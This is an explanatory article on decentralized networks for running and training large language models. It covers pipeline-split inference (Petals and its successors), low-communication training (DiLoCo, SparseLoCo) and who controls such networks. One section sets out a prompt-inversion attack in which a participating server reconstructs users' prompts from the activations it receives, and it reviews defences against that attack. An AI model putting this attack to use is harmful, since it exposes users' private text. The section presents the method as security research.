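# Decentralized and peer-to-peer networks for AI inference and training

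## What is decentralized in a decentralized AI network

A decentralized AI network runs or trains an AI model on computers that belong to many separate owners and exchange data over the public internet. More commonly, one company runs a model in its own data centres and sells access to it. Since about 2020, researchers, startups and hobbyists have built decentralized networks. Some split one large model across volunteers' machines, some train a new model on servers in several countries, and some pay participants in cryptocurrency. The builders mostly hope to pool enough hardware to work on models that none of them could afford alone, and to reduce a few large companies' control over AI.

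### Weights, training and the bandwidth problem

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with all the weights and a fast enough machine can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, and such a model is called open-weight. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and for most people it happens far away. *Do we really need big data centers for AI* (2025), from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes how a query travels from the user's computer to the cloud, where powerful hardware generates an answer and sends it back.

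Training is how the weights get their values. The training program feeds the model text, compares its guess at each next fragment with the fragment that really followed, and computes a gradient. The gradient has one number per weight: how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb a run takes six FLOP per weight per fragment, so 10 billion weights and a trillion fragments come to 6 × 10²² FLOP. (The field calls these fragments tokens. They have nothing to do with cryptocurrency tokens.)

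A gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. When many GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic, train one model together, they normally have to combine their gradients after every step. Links inside a data centre are fast enough for this. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports 800 gigabits per second between GPUs at the company's new Atlanta site. A typical home upload link is more than 13,000 times slower, at about 60 megabits per second, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated how long training DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take at that speed. Each exchange of gradients would take about 8 days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges required would take around 5,000 years. A single 800-gigabit link would carry the same exchange in under a minute, and a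 data centre has many links working at once.

Anyone who wants to train over the internet has to send much less data and choose how to divide the work between nodes. A node is one participant's machine or cluster, such as a home PC or a server with eight data-centre GPUs.

In data parallelism, every node holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The nodes then average their updates so the copies stay identical. If a node leaves, the others still have the whole model. But each node needs enough memory for the model and the working data of training, which together take far more memory than the weights alone. Gensyn, a company building a decentralized training network, estimates in its essay *GPT@home* that GPT-4 needs over 10 terabytes of memory, while an H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes. To save bandwidth, nodes can train alone for many steps and then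 send only the total change in their copy, called the pseudo-gradient.

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers, the stages that every input passes through in order. The first node computes its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next layers, and so on down the chain. In training, gradients then travel back along the same chain. This lets small machines help run or train a model that none of them could hold alone. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion weights fills 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of the best gaming card. However, nodes late in the chain sit idle until the earlier ones finish, and if the only node with a given layer drops out, the whole computation stops.

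Some networks add money, usually through a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep matching copies of, so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. A token is a unit of value on that ledger, which its holder can sell. Stake is tokens that participants lock in the network to gain influence and may forfeit if they cheat. Many networks also have validators, participants who score others' work and so decide who gets paid or whose work the network uses.

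### From volunteer computing to shared training

Volunteer computing predates decentralized AI networks. SETI@home, launched in 1999, sent radio-telescope recordings to home PCs, which searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Gensyn reports that it had over 5 million participants at its peak. Folding@home followed in 2000 with simulations of protein folding, and in 2002 BOINC gave other research projects a platform for volunteer computing. Volunteers later supplied computing for game engines too. The Go program LeelaZero played more than ten million games against itself on volunteers' machines between 2017 and 2021.

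SETI@home suited slow connections because its volunteers' PCs never had to send each other anything. If a PC dropped out, another could redo its batch. Training a single neural network is much harder to distribute. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) explains that the machines have to communicate far more, and that there is no natural way to restart a failed piece of the job. Learning@home, a 2020 design by Ryabinin and Gusev, was an early attempt to address these problems. It spread a model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few work on any given input, over many computers. Ryabinin and Gusev tested it only in simulated conditions.

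Diskin and colleagues then tried shared training with real volunteers, recruiting 30 Bengali speakers and 10 outsiders to train a language model for Bengali, which had few such models. The volunteers brought 91 devices, most of which took part for short periods. The run took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as the researchers' comparison run on eight data-centre GPUs. The average device used about 7 gigabytes of traffic an hour, roughly as much as streaming high-quality video. The resulting model scored 92.0% on sorting Bengali news articles, against 90.1% for XLM-R Large, a far bigger multilingual model trained on five hundred data-centre GPUs. It scored slightly lower than XLM-R Large on recognizing names.

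The model's tiny size, 17 million weights, helped a great deal. An allowlist controlled who could take part in the "open collaboration". At least one "backbone" machine with a stable connection had to be online at all times to admit newcomers, and the researchers ran 16 rented cloud GPUs alongside the volunteers' devices.

### Four questions in one word

The Bengali run, like nearly every project since, was decentralized in only some respects. It is clearer to ask separately who owns the hardware, who may join, who coordinates the work, and who holds the weights.

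Networks range from permissionless, where anyone who follows the protocol can join, to whitelisted, where an operator approves each participant. Coordination is harder to classify, because something has to assign work, detect failed nodes and decide whose results count. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways of centralizing it. In algorithmic centralisation, all copies of the model synchronize through one server, while in operational centralisation, an organisation directs and monitors the GPUs. Groups that train a model together often publish its weights. Vxtzq (2026), the developer of the hobby project CrowdGPT, also offers its model under the permissive MIT licence.

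Training across distant sites does not by itself make a network decentralised. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, through a dedicated fibre network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over more modest links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In both cases one company owns the machines, admits no one else and runs everything. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for runs on community-provided hardware without a central coordinator.

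Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the startup Prime Intellect, and it fits only half of that definition. Ownership was spread out: *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) counts 30 independent hardware providers. The launch post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute, but through the company's platform, and later projects class the run as whitelisted. All nodes were on one shared private network. Each sent a signal every two seconds to a master store, and the system dropped any node that sent no signal for six seconds. The model's weights are public.

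The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was more open, since anyone could join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 different participants over the run. But each was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs of a more recent generation than the H100, so practically no private individual could have joined.

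The run's coordination is harder to classify as centralized or decentralized. The run used Bittensor, a network that pays participants in tokens and is divided into subnets, which are separate markets with their own tasks and scoring rules. A validator chose which participants' updates went into the model, and a single company, Cloudflare, stored the updates. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused a Bittensor co-founder of keeping control of the network. He disputes this, and specifically denies that he can suspend a subnet's token payments.

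A network can also coordinate on a public blockchain while restricting who can join. Psyche, a training network from the startup Nous Research, coordinates on the public blockchain Solana, which Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents as making it "censorship-resistant". But Lidin and colleagues list its main training run as whitelisted.

Marketplaces rent out computers that belong to many different owners. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes companies pitching an "Airbnb for AI inference", with profits still unproven. In the simplest version, a customer rents one whole machine and loads a model onto it. Each job needs only one owner's hardware, and the company running the marketplace handles listings and payments. A customer who loads private weights also puts them on a stranger's computer.

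A person who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a home PC is not using a network, but the distinction between local and networked use is not always sharp. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that may run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another node, or split the model across several nodes.

| Case | Who owns the hardware | Who may join | Who runs the coordination | Who holds the weights |
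|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, several distant sites | The company | No one else | The company | The company, unless it publishes them |
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 providers | Approved participants | Prime Intellect | Anyone who downloads them |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | Anyone with eight B200s | A validator, using Bittensor and Cloudflare | Anyone who downloads them |
| Marketplace for single machines | Many owners | Owners who accept the company's terms | The marketplace company | The customer, and possibly the machine's owner |
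| Model on a home PC | The user | No one else | No one | The user |

The home PC is probably the most decentralized row if "decentralized" means that nobody else can interfere, although it looks like the least decentralized if the word means having many participants.

### What counts as a chokepoint

Much of the interest in these networks, from both enthusiasts and worried regulators, is about whether anyone can interfere with their use. A chokepoint is a position from which one party, or a few, can stop a use of AI that others want to continue. If the participants lose interest, nobody has used a chokepoint, and a supplier doesn't hold one if its customers can quickly replace it. The term applies whether or not stopping the use would be good, since a company could use a chokepoint to cut off a fraudster and a government could use the same one to cut off its critics.

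It matters a lot whether someone can stop one user, one model or a whole network, because a party may be able to do one of these and not the others. Stopping one user is the easiest. A hosted service can close the user's account, though the person may well find another service. Stopping a model means that nobody can run it any more. A company that alone holds the weights can decide to do this, but for an open-weight model somebody would have to reach every copy. Stopping a whole network requires taking away something that all its participants depend on, whatever model they run. For example, Covenant-72B's validator could leave out one participant's updates without harming the run, but if Cloudflare had refused to store the updates, everyone would have had to pause, at least until they found storage elsewhere.

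Kryś and colleagues write that a true peer-to-peer network, where the nodes start and coordinate all tasks among themselves, has "no central choke point". They see this partly as a danger, since governments may one day need to shut down a model that is misaligned or that people are misusing. They also wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized yet.

Chokepoints can also be temporary. While INTELLECT-1 was training, whoever controlled the shared private network and the master store could have halted the run. After Prime Intellect published the weights, shutting down both would not have affected anyone running the model.

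## Running one model across many people's machines

Most people's computers don't have enough memory to run a large open-weight model. BLOOM, which the research project BigScience released in 2022, has 176 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 352 gigabytes, while a cheap gaming card has 8 gigabytes of memory. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by applying pipeline parallelism to inference on volunteers' machines, so it works only for a model that someone has already trained and published.

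### How Petals produces an answer

Participants in Petals run a server, a client or both. A server is a node with a GPU that holds several consecutive layers and computes them for anyone who asks. A client is the program on the user's own machine, which needs no GPU. For BLOOM it needed 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Generating text works like this:

1. The client looks for servers in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store between them, with no central copy. Each server lists its layers and its speed there.
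2. The client measures the delay to nearby servers and picks the chain that covers every layer in the least time.
3. The client turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, using the model's embeddings, a table with one such list per token. The table is a small part of the model, so the client keeps its own copy.
4. The client sends these lists to the first server, and the activations pass from server to server down the chain.
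5. The client receives the last server's activations, computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It then sends the new token down the chain and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

To process a new token, each layer needs values it computed for all the earlier tokens. Servers keep these values in an attention cache until the session ends, so after the prompt, only one token's activations have to cross the network at a time. For a model the size of GPT-3, the cache for a 2,048-token text takes up 9.6 gigabytes.

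When a volunteer switches off their computer without warning, the attention cache stored on it is lost. Restarting the answer after every failure would be slow, because a long answer that depends on many home computers will often hit at least one. Petals, described in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by having the client keep a copy of each server's inputs. If a server disconnects, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the stored inputs in one go, so it can rebuild the cache and the answer can continue.

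The researchers tested how Petals handles failures by running a version of BLOOM with 7 billion weights on four GPUs and simulating failures. When 1 in 1,000 transfers failed, Petals processed 7.8 tokens per second on 1,024-token texts, against 0.5 for a system that restarted from scratch after a failure. Each text needed about 4,000 transfers, four per token, so the restarting system would complete fewer than 2% of its attempts. With no failures, the restarting system was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second against 10.7. The researchers attributed this to their code being less mature.

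If no online server holds some layer, nobody can use the model, and if only a slow server holds it, everyone has to wait. A new server looks in the directory for the stretch of layers with the least capacity and loads those. Servers repeat the check periodically but switch only if they expect total throughput to rise by at least 20%, because switching wipes their attention caches. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers that came and went in a daily cycle, with only 15 to 25 online at the quietest times. Throughput mostly stayed within 10–15% of the theoretical best. When servers chose layers at random, they usually couldn't form a complete chain.

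Storing each of BLOOM's weights in one byte instead of two shortens the chain of servers by cutting the number of 8-gigabyte cards needed from 44 to 22, with almost no effect on the model's benchmark scores. Petals also compresses the activations, which halves the traffic between servers.

Users can also fine-tune a model through Petals, which means training it further for a particular task. The client holds a small set of extra weights, and the servers compute gradients without changing their own layers. Many users can therefore train their own extra weights using the same servers at once.

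### What Petals was faster than

Petals is advertised as "up to 10x faster than offloading", which is what someone with one small GPU might otherwise do. With offloading, the weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory, and the computer copies the whole model to the GPU, a few layers at a time, for every token. BLOOM at one byte per weight is 176 gigabytes, and the fastest connection that Borzunov and colleagues considered carries 32 gigabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least 5.5 seconds, however fast the GPU is.

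The 2023 tests used BLOOM and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights. The speeds are for one user and short texts, and the delays are round-trip times.

| Model and hardware | Connection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three 16 GB T4 GPUs | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 70B, offloading (measured) | None | 0.14 |
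| BLOOM, three 80 GB A100 GPUs | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, A100s divided into 12 virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | Internet, 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 |
| BLOOM, three A100s in one machine | None | 2.46 |
| BLOOM, offloading (theoretical best) | None | 0.18 |

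For Llama 2, Petals was 11 to 16 times as fast as offloading. For BLOOM, it ran at up to 9.5 times the theoretical maximum speed of offloading, and at 4.6 times that speed on the 14 real servers, which belonged to individuals and university labs. The slogan is therefore roughly fair, but offloading is a weak baseline, and one machine with enough GPU memory was faster than every networked set-up.

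The comparison also assumes one user waiting for one answer. With a large batch of texts, offloading can copy each layer once and use it on thousands of tokens. With such batches, the 14 real servers processed 179 tokens per second, while offloading could in theory reach 170 on one A100.

### Why delay matters more than bandwidth

Llama 2 ran just as fast when its network connection was cut from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second. Between layers, Llama 2 70B represents each token as 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A 100-megabit connection sends that in about 1.3 milliseconds. But even a tiny message takes tens of milliseconds to cross an ocean, and this delay recurs for every token because the client can't begin the next token until it knows the current one.

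The table shows this quite precisely. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, each Llama 2 token took 637 milliseconds instead of 437. The extra 200 milliseconds match four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: from the client to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the client. As an approximation:

time per token = total computing time + (number of servers + 1) × one-way delay

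Suppose computing each token takes 100 milliseconds in total and each network trip takes 50. A chain of two servers then produces 4 tokens per second, ten servers produce about 1.5, and the 22 servers that BLOOM needs on 8-gigabyte cards produce 0.8. In the BLOOM tests, the same network delay added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with 12.

Unlike generated tokens, a prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the client can send them together. A 4,000-token prompt produces about 65 megabytes of activations at each hop, which take about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Five hops would take 26 seconds if every server waited for the whole prompt, but software can send it in pieces so that the transfers overlap. Compressing the activations to half their size also halves the transfer time.

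### Sharing the wait

A server is mostly idle while one user's activations are travelling, so it can also work for other users. In the 2022 tests, Borzunov and colleagues had eight clients use 12 servers at once over connections with a 100-millisecond delay. Each client was only about 20% slower than a client on its own, so the swarm produced more than six times as much text as it did for one client.

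This makes split inference better suited to processing many documents overnight than to chatting. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, an extension of Petals for this kind of work. BloomBee divides a batch into smaller groups, so that the GPUs can compute one group while the network carries another, and compresses the activations without losing information. On three gaming GPUs with emulated 20-megabit connections, it ran a model with 30 billion weights at a total of 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 2 tokens per second for each request. The total was 1.76 times that of Petals.

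Using fewer machines can increase throughput. Chen and colleagues moved the attention caches from the GPUs to main memory, which let the same model fit on two GPUs instead of three. With 20 megabits per second of bandwidth, throughput rose by 22% because the activations made one fewer hop between machines.

Speculative decoding can instead reduce the number of trips through the chain. A small model on the user's side guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the time saved. If N nodes take t₀ to compute each token and each link has a delay of t₁, then k tokens normally take k(t₀ + (N − 1)t₁). If the large model accepts all k guesses, they take kt₀ + (N − 1)t₁, because the network delay occurs only once. With five nodes, 10 milliseconds of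 computing and a 50-millisecond delay, four tokens would take 240 milliseconds instead of 840. The formula leaves out the time needed to make the guesses.

Song and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 2.59 times from speculation, but their nodes had 100-gigabit links, so the result is weak evidence for home connections. Chen and colleagues found that speculation helped only inside a data centre, and BloomBee switched it off in every test on a slower connection. The number of users probably explains much of the difference. For one user of a model as wide as Llama 2 70B, sending eight guesses at 100 megabits per second takes about 10 milliseconds per hop, which is well worth it to save several trips. For 32 users at once, sending eight guesses each takes a third of a second per hop.

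### What the servers can read

Petals has a serious privacy problem. The first server in a chain receives the prompt's embeddings and can use the public embedding table to look up the token each one stands for. It can read the answer the same way, because the client sends each new token down the same chain. Encrypting the connections keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but a server has to decrypt the activations to work on them.

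Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that a server can turn the activations it receives back into text, even after many layers have transformed them. The attacking server does its share of the work correctly but records what it receives. Because the weights are public, it can guess an input, run the guess through the earlier layers and compare the result with the recorded activations. It then adjusts the guess to shrink the difference. Many meaningless inputs produce similar activations, so the method keeps the guess close to the embeddings of real tokens and favours text that reads plausibly.

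Qu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-65B, with the model's layers divided among four participants and the last one as the attacker, which is the hardest position to attack from. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, while the best earlier method recovered 22.8%. It still recovered 79.5% after random noise was added to the activations. They found that the standard defences either made the model's answers much worse or slowed it down too much.

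Keeping the first layers on the user's own machine prevents the simple lookup but not this attack. Qu and colleagues already assumed that the user ran the first quarter of the model.

A newer defence discards information before anything leaves the user's machine. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), the user's device runs the first four layers, with a small "privacy adapter" after each. The adapter compresses the activations into a much shorter list of numbers and then expands them again. During training, one program tries to recover the text while the adapters learn to prevent this without harming the model's predictions. The compression tends to remove rare words, such as the name of a disease, and keep common ones. The defence reduced recovery of sensitive tokens by 15–35% and added less than 9% to the delay.

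This is useful but far from secrecy. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion weights, shared between one device and one cloud server and not among a swarm of strangers. They also prove that there is an unavoidable trade-off, since activations that say nothing about the prompt would be useless for continuing it. For sensitive text, Borzunov and colleagues recommend using only trusted servers or setting up a private swarm. (A server could also return false results, which is a separate problem.)

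### Petals today and its successors

Development of Petals seems to have stopped. The newest version on its package page dates from September 2023, and the page still features Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, which are obsolete. As of April 2025, the last change to the code was in September 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The public swarm may still be running, since volunteers can keep using old software.

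Even when it was active, the public service was slow. The package page lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B, but the release notes from when Petals added Falcon 180B to its own chatbot give a speed of about 2. Volunteers also had little reason to stay. Anyone could use the swarm without contributing to it, and the reward for hosting ten or more layers was having your name shown on a web page. Some later networks pay the people who run the servers instead.

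SwarmLLM, an open-source program in alpha, is probably the closest successor. A new installation automatically joins a public swarm through a built-in address. In September 2026 its developers reported running a model with 14 billion weights across three machines on two continents, but they gave no speed. At four bits per weight, such a model takes about 7 gigabytes and fits on many gaming cards, so the demonstration is better evidence that the software works than that people need it. SwarmLLM encrypts traffic between machines and has an optional mode in which the user's computer holds the first and last layers. The developers promise that no other machine sees the plain text in this mode, but the machines in the middle still receive activations, which are all that Qu and colleagues' attack requires.

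AI agents are harder to run across many machines than chat because their prompts are so long. According to SwarmLLM's documentation, the agent OpenClaw starts with a prompt of about 14,600 tokens. For a model as wide as Llama 2 70B, sending the uncompressed activations for that prompt from one machine to the next would take 19 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the company Gradient that tries to choose better chains. Its scheduler keeps each chain within one region and uses as few servers as possible, then picks a route for each request according to current delays. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on seven gaming GPUs about 10 milliseconds apart. In the test with the widest gap, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, against 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. Its average advantage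 across all the tests was much smaller, at 1.58 times. They didn't compare it with Petals. They write of "volunteer nodes", but the GPUs were in data centres, which usually have better connections than homes.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, change the model so that one pass through the chain of machines produces a whole passage. The model starts from random noise, and each group of layers refines the entire output. On three distant machines, a model of this kind with 10 billion weights produced 335 tokens per second, compared with 2.80 to 2.86 for an ordinary model of comparable shape that needed one pass per token. Both models had random weights, so the test measured speed, not text quality. Toth and Oprisa have trained only small models this way, and the method can't speed up the open-weight models that people already use.

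Another project, exo, mainly joins devices on one local network, where delays are very short, according to SwarmLLM's comparison of its rivals. That suits a person who owns several computers, but exo doesn't pool the hardware of strangers.

### When splitting a model is worth it

If a model doesn't fit on someone's computer, the simplest alternative to a swarm is to compress the model further. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes, which is too much for one 24-gigabyte card but not for two in the same PC. A model with 32 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one card. Running the model on one PC is much faster than running it across a chain of computers on the internet, and nobody else receives the text.

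In SwarmLLM's own measurements, a model with 7 billion weights produced 27 tokens per second on a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. It still produced 6.8 when the developers restricted the GPU's memory so that some layers had to run on the laptop's processor. The ordinary model in Toth and Oprisa's test produced well below 6.8 tokens per second, on far more expensive hardware. Smaller models have also improved so much since 2022 that one small enough for a single gaming card will nearly always give better answers than BLOOM.

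Splitting makes more sense for the largest open-weight models, which no home computer can hold even after compression. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, needs about 335 gigabytes at four bits per weight, or at least 14 cards with 24 gigabytes each. If each trip between machines takes 50 milliseconds and the computing for each token takes 100 milliseconds in total, a chain of 14 machines would produce about 1.2 tokens per second. A short answer of 200 tokens would take nearly three minutes. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens would take more than two hours. Offloading is also less impractical for large models like DeepSeek v3 than it was for BLOOM, because they use only some of their weights for each token.

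Splitting a model looks most worthwhile for a few organisations that trust each other and have large GPUs, short delays between them and a lot of text to process. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that labs sharing a private dataset could set up their own isolated swarm, which would be faster than each lab running the model separately. A home user who wants quick, private answers is usually better off with a smaller model.

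## Training full copies of a model that rarely synchronize

Petals and its successors can only run a model that someone has already trained. Training a new one over the internet is harder, because in ordinary data parallelism the nodes must exchange an update for every weight after every step. This is why Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek v3 over home connections would take 5,000 years. Even with a ten-minute wait after every step, an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would limit the nodes to a model with about 600 million weights.

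To get around this, nodes can exchange updates less often, make each update smaller, or keep training while the data travels.

### Local steps and the outer update

Nodes can exchange updates less often by training alone for many steps and then averaging the results. This idea dates back to at least 1993. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, list several reinventions of it, including local SGD and federated averaging. The version that most language-model projects build on is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). One round works like this:

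1. Every node starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Node i trains its copy alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with the weights θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into changes to the weights.
3. The node computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the average, Δ.
5. Every node applies the same outer update to the shared weights and starts the next round from the result.

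The outer update has two parts:

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)

Here v is the momentum, a running total of the average changes from past rounds. β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old changes fade from that total, and α, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the update. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new shared weights are the average of the nodes' weights.

For example, suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00 and two nodes change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With β = 0.9, α = 0.5 and v = 0.05 from the previous round, v becomes 0.125 and the new weight is about 0.904. The weight moves past 0.92 because earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

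Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, using eight nodes that exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower number means the model predicts text better. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of data and computing, although it exchanged updates 500 times as often. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The nodes started from a model that had already been trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, but starting from scratch made very little difference.

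DiLoCo alone isn't enough to train very large models over home connections. Exchanging every 500 steps would cut Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years to about 10. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 and found that even with 300 steps between exchanges, the nodes would need connections of 1.7 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing.

### What extra copies cost

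When Douillard and colleagues added nodes, they gave each new node extra data, so those tests don't show how efficiently a larger group learns. Charles and colleagues instead fixed the total amount of data and divided it among one, two, four or eight copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows some of their losses, which measure prediction error. The percentages compare eight copies with ordinary data parallelism.

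| Weights in the model | Ordinary data parallelism | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 (+3.9%) |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 (+1.7%) |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 (+1.1%) |

DiLoCo with one copy beat ordinary training, so the outer update seems to help even when there are no other copies to synchronize with. Each doubling of the number of copies made the model worse, though less so for larger models.

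An increase of 1% or 2% in loss sounds trivial, but it takes a lot of computing to remove. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, where L is the loss, N the number of weights and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Training eight copies instead of one raises the loss by about 2.4%. The model would need about 1.28 times as many weights to offset that increase. Charles and colleagues used 20 training tokens per weight, so computing grows with the square of the model's size, and the larger model would need about 1.6 times as much. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times from the same study, which is like losing a third of the computing. The losses for the model with 2.4 billion weights alone imply only about 1.3 times as much computing.

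For larger networks there is much less evidence. Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 nodes might need 6 times as much computing as centralized training, but it got this number by extending the trend from eight copies. The formula above would give almost 9 times. It is also unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. With four copies it was 0.3% at 2.4 billion weights, 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (For the two largest models, Charles and colleagues predicted good training settings from smaller models and didn't search for the best ones, which may have affected the results.)

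Part of the problem is that the nodes' updates point in different directions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) found that the updates, called pseudo-gradients, from any two nodes are almost at right angles. Averaging M equally long updates at right angles to each other gives an update only 1/√M as long, which is about 35% of the original length with eight nodes and 25% with 16. For all weights except the embeddings, the team therefore averaged the updates' lengths and directions separately, then combined them. With 16 copies of a model with 2 billion weights, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

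The loss from extra copies and the memory that each full copy needs are both reasons to prefer a few powerful nodes to thousands of gaming PCs.

### Spreading out the exchange

With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo sends 500 times less data in total, but it sends the data in one burst while every GPU waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads this burst over the whole round. It divides the weights into fragments and gives each fragment p its own place in the schedule, tₚ. The nodes exchange fragment p only at steps t where

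t mod H = tₚ

"t mod H" is the remainder after dividing t by H. If H is 24 and there are 24 fragments, the nodes exchange a different fragment after each step, so they exchange each fragment once every 24 steps. They send the same total amount of data as in DiLoCo, but never the whole model at once.

The nodes also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and they use the averaged version when it arrives a few steps later. It is slightly out of date by then, but this does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo and 4-bit updates together put about 100 times less load on the connection than ordinary data parallelism.

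### Sending only the largest changes

Nodes can shrink an update in two ways. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. With 4 bits, for example, a number can take only 16 values. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so many methods use error feedback, in which the node saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update.

SparseLoCo combines all of this with local training. It comes from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. After H local steps, node i has a pseudo-gradient Δᵢ, as in DiLoCo, and a buffer eᵢ of changes it hasn't yet sent. It then computes:

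eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

The first line shrinks the buffer's old contents by 5%, because β is 0.95, and adds the new changes. In the second, Top picks the largest values in each block of 4,096, Q rounds them to 2 bits each, and the node sends the result, sᵢ. The third line subtracts sᵢ from the buffer, so the smaller values and the rounding errors stay in it. Finally, all nodes multiply the average of the sᵢ by α and subtract it from the shared weights.

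The buffer lets a node send small but steady changes after a delay. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round, but only values above 0.05 make it into the top group. The weight's entry in the buffer is 0.02 after the first round, 0.039 after the second and 0.057 after the third, when the node sends it.

SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo gave poor results, and they argue that SparseLoCo's buffer can replace the momentum because it also accumulates changes from past rounds. In their test on a model with 512 million weights, DiLoCo had a loss of 2.760 with momentum and 2.868 without it. When each node instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo does with its buffer, the loss was 2.761.

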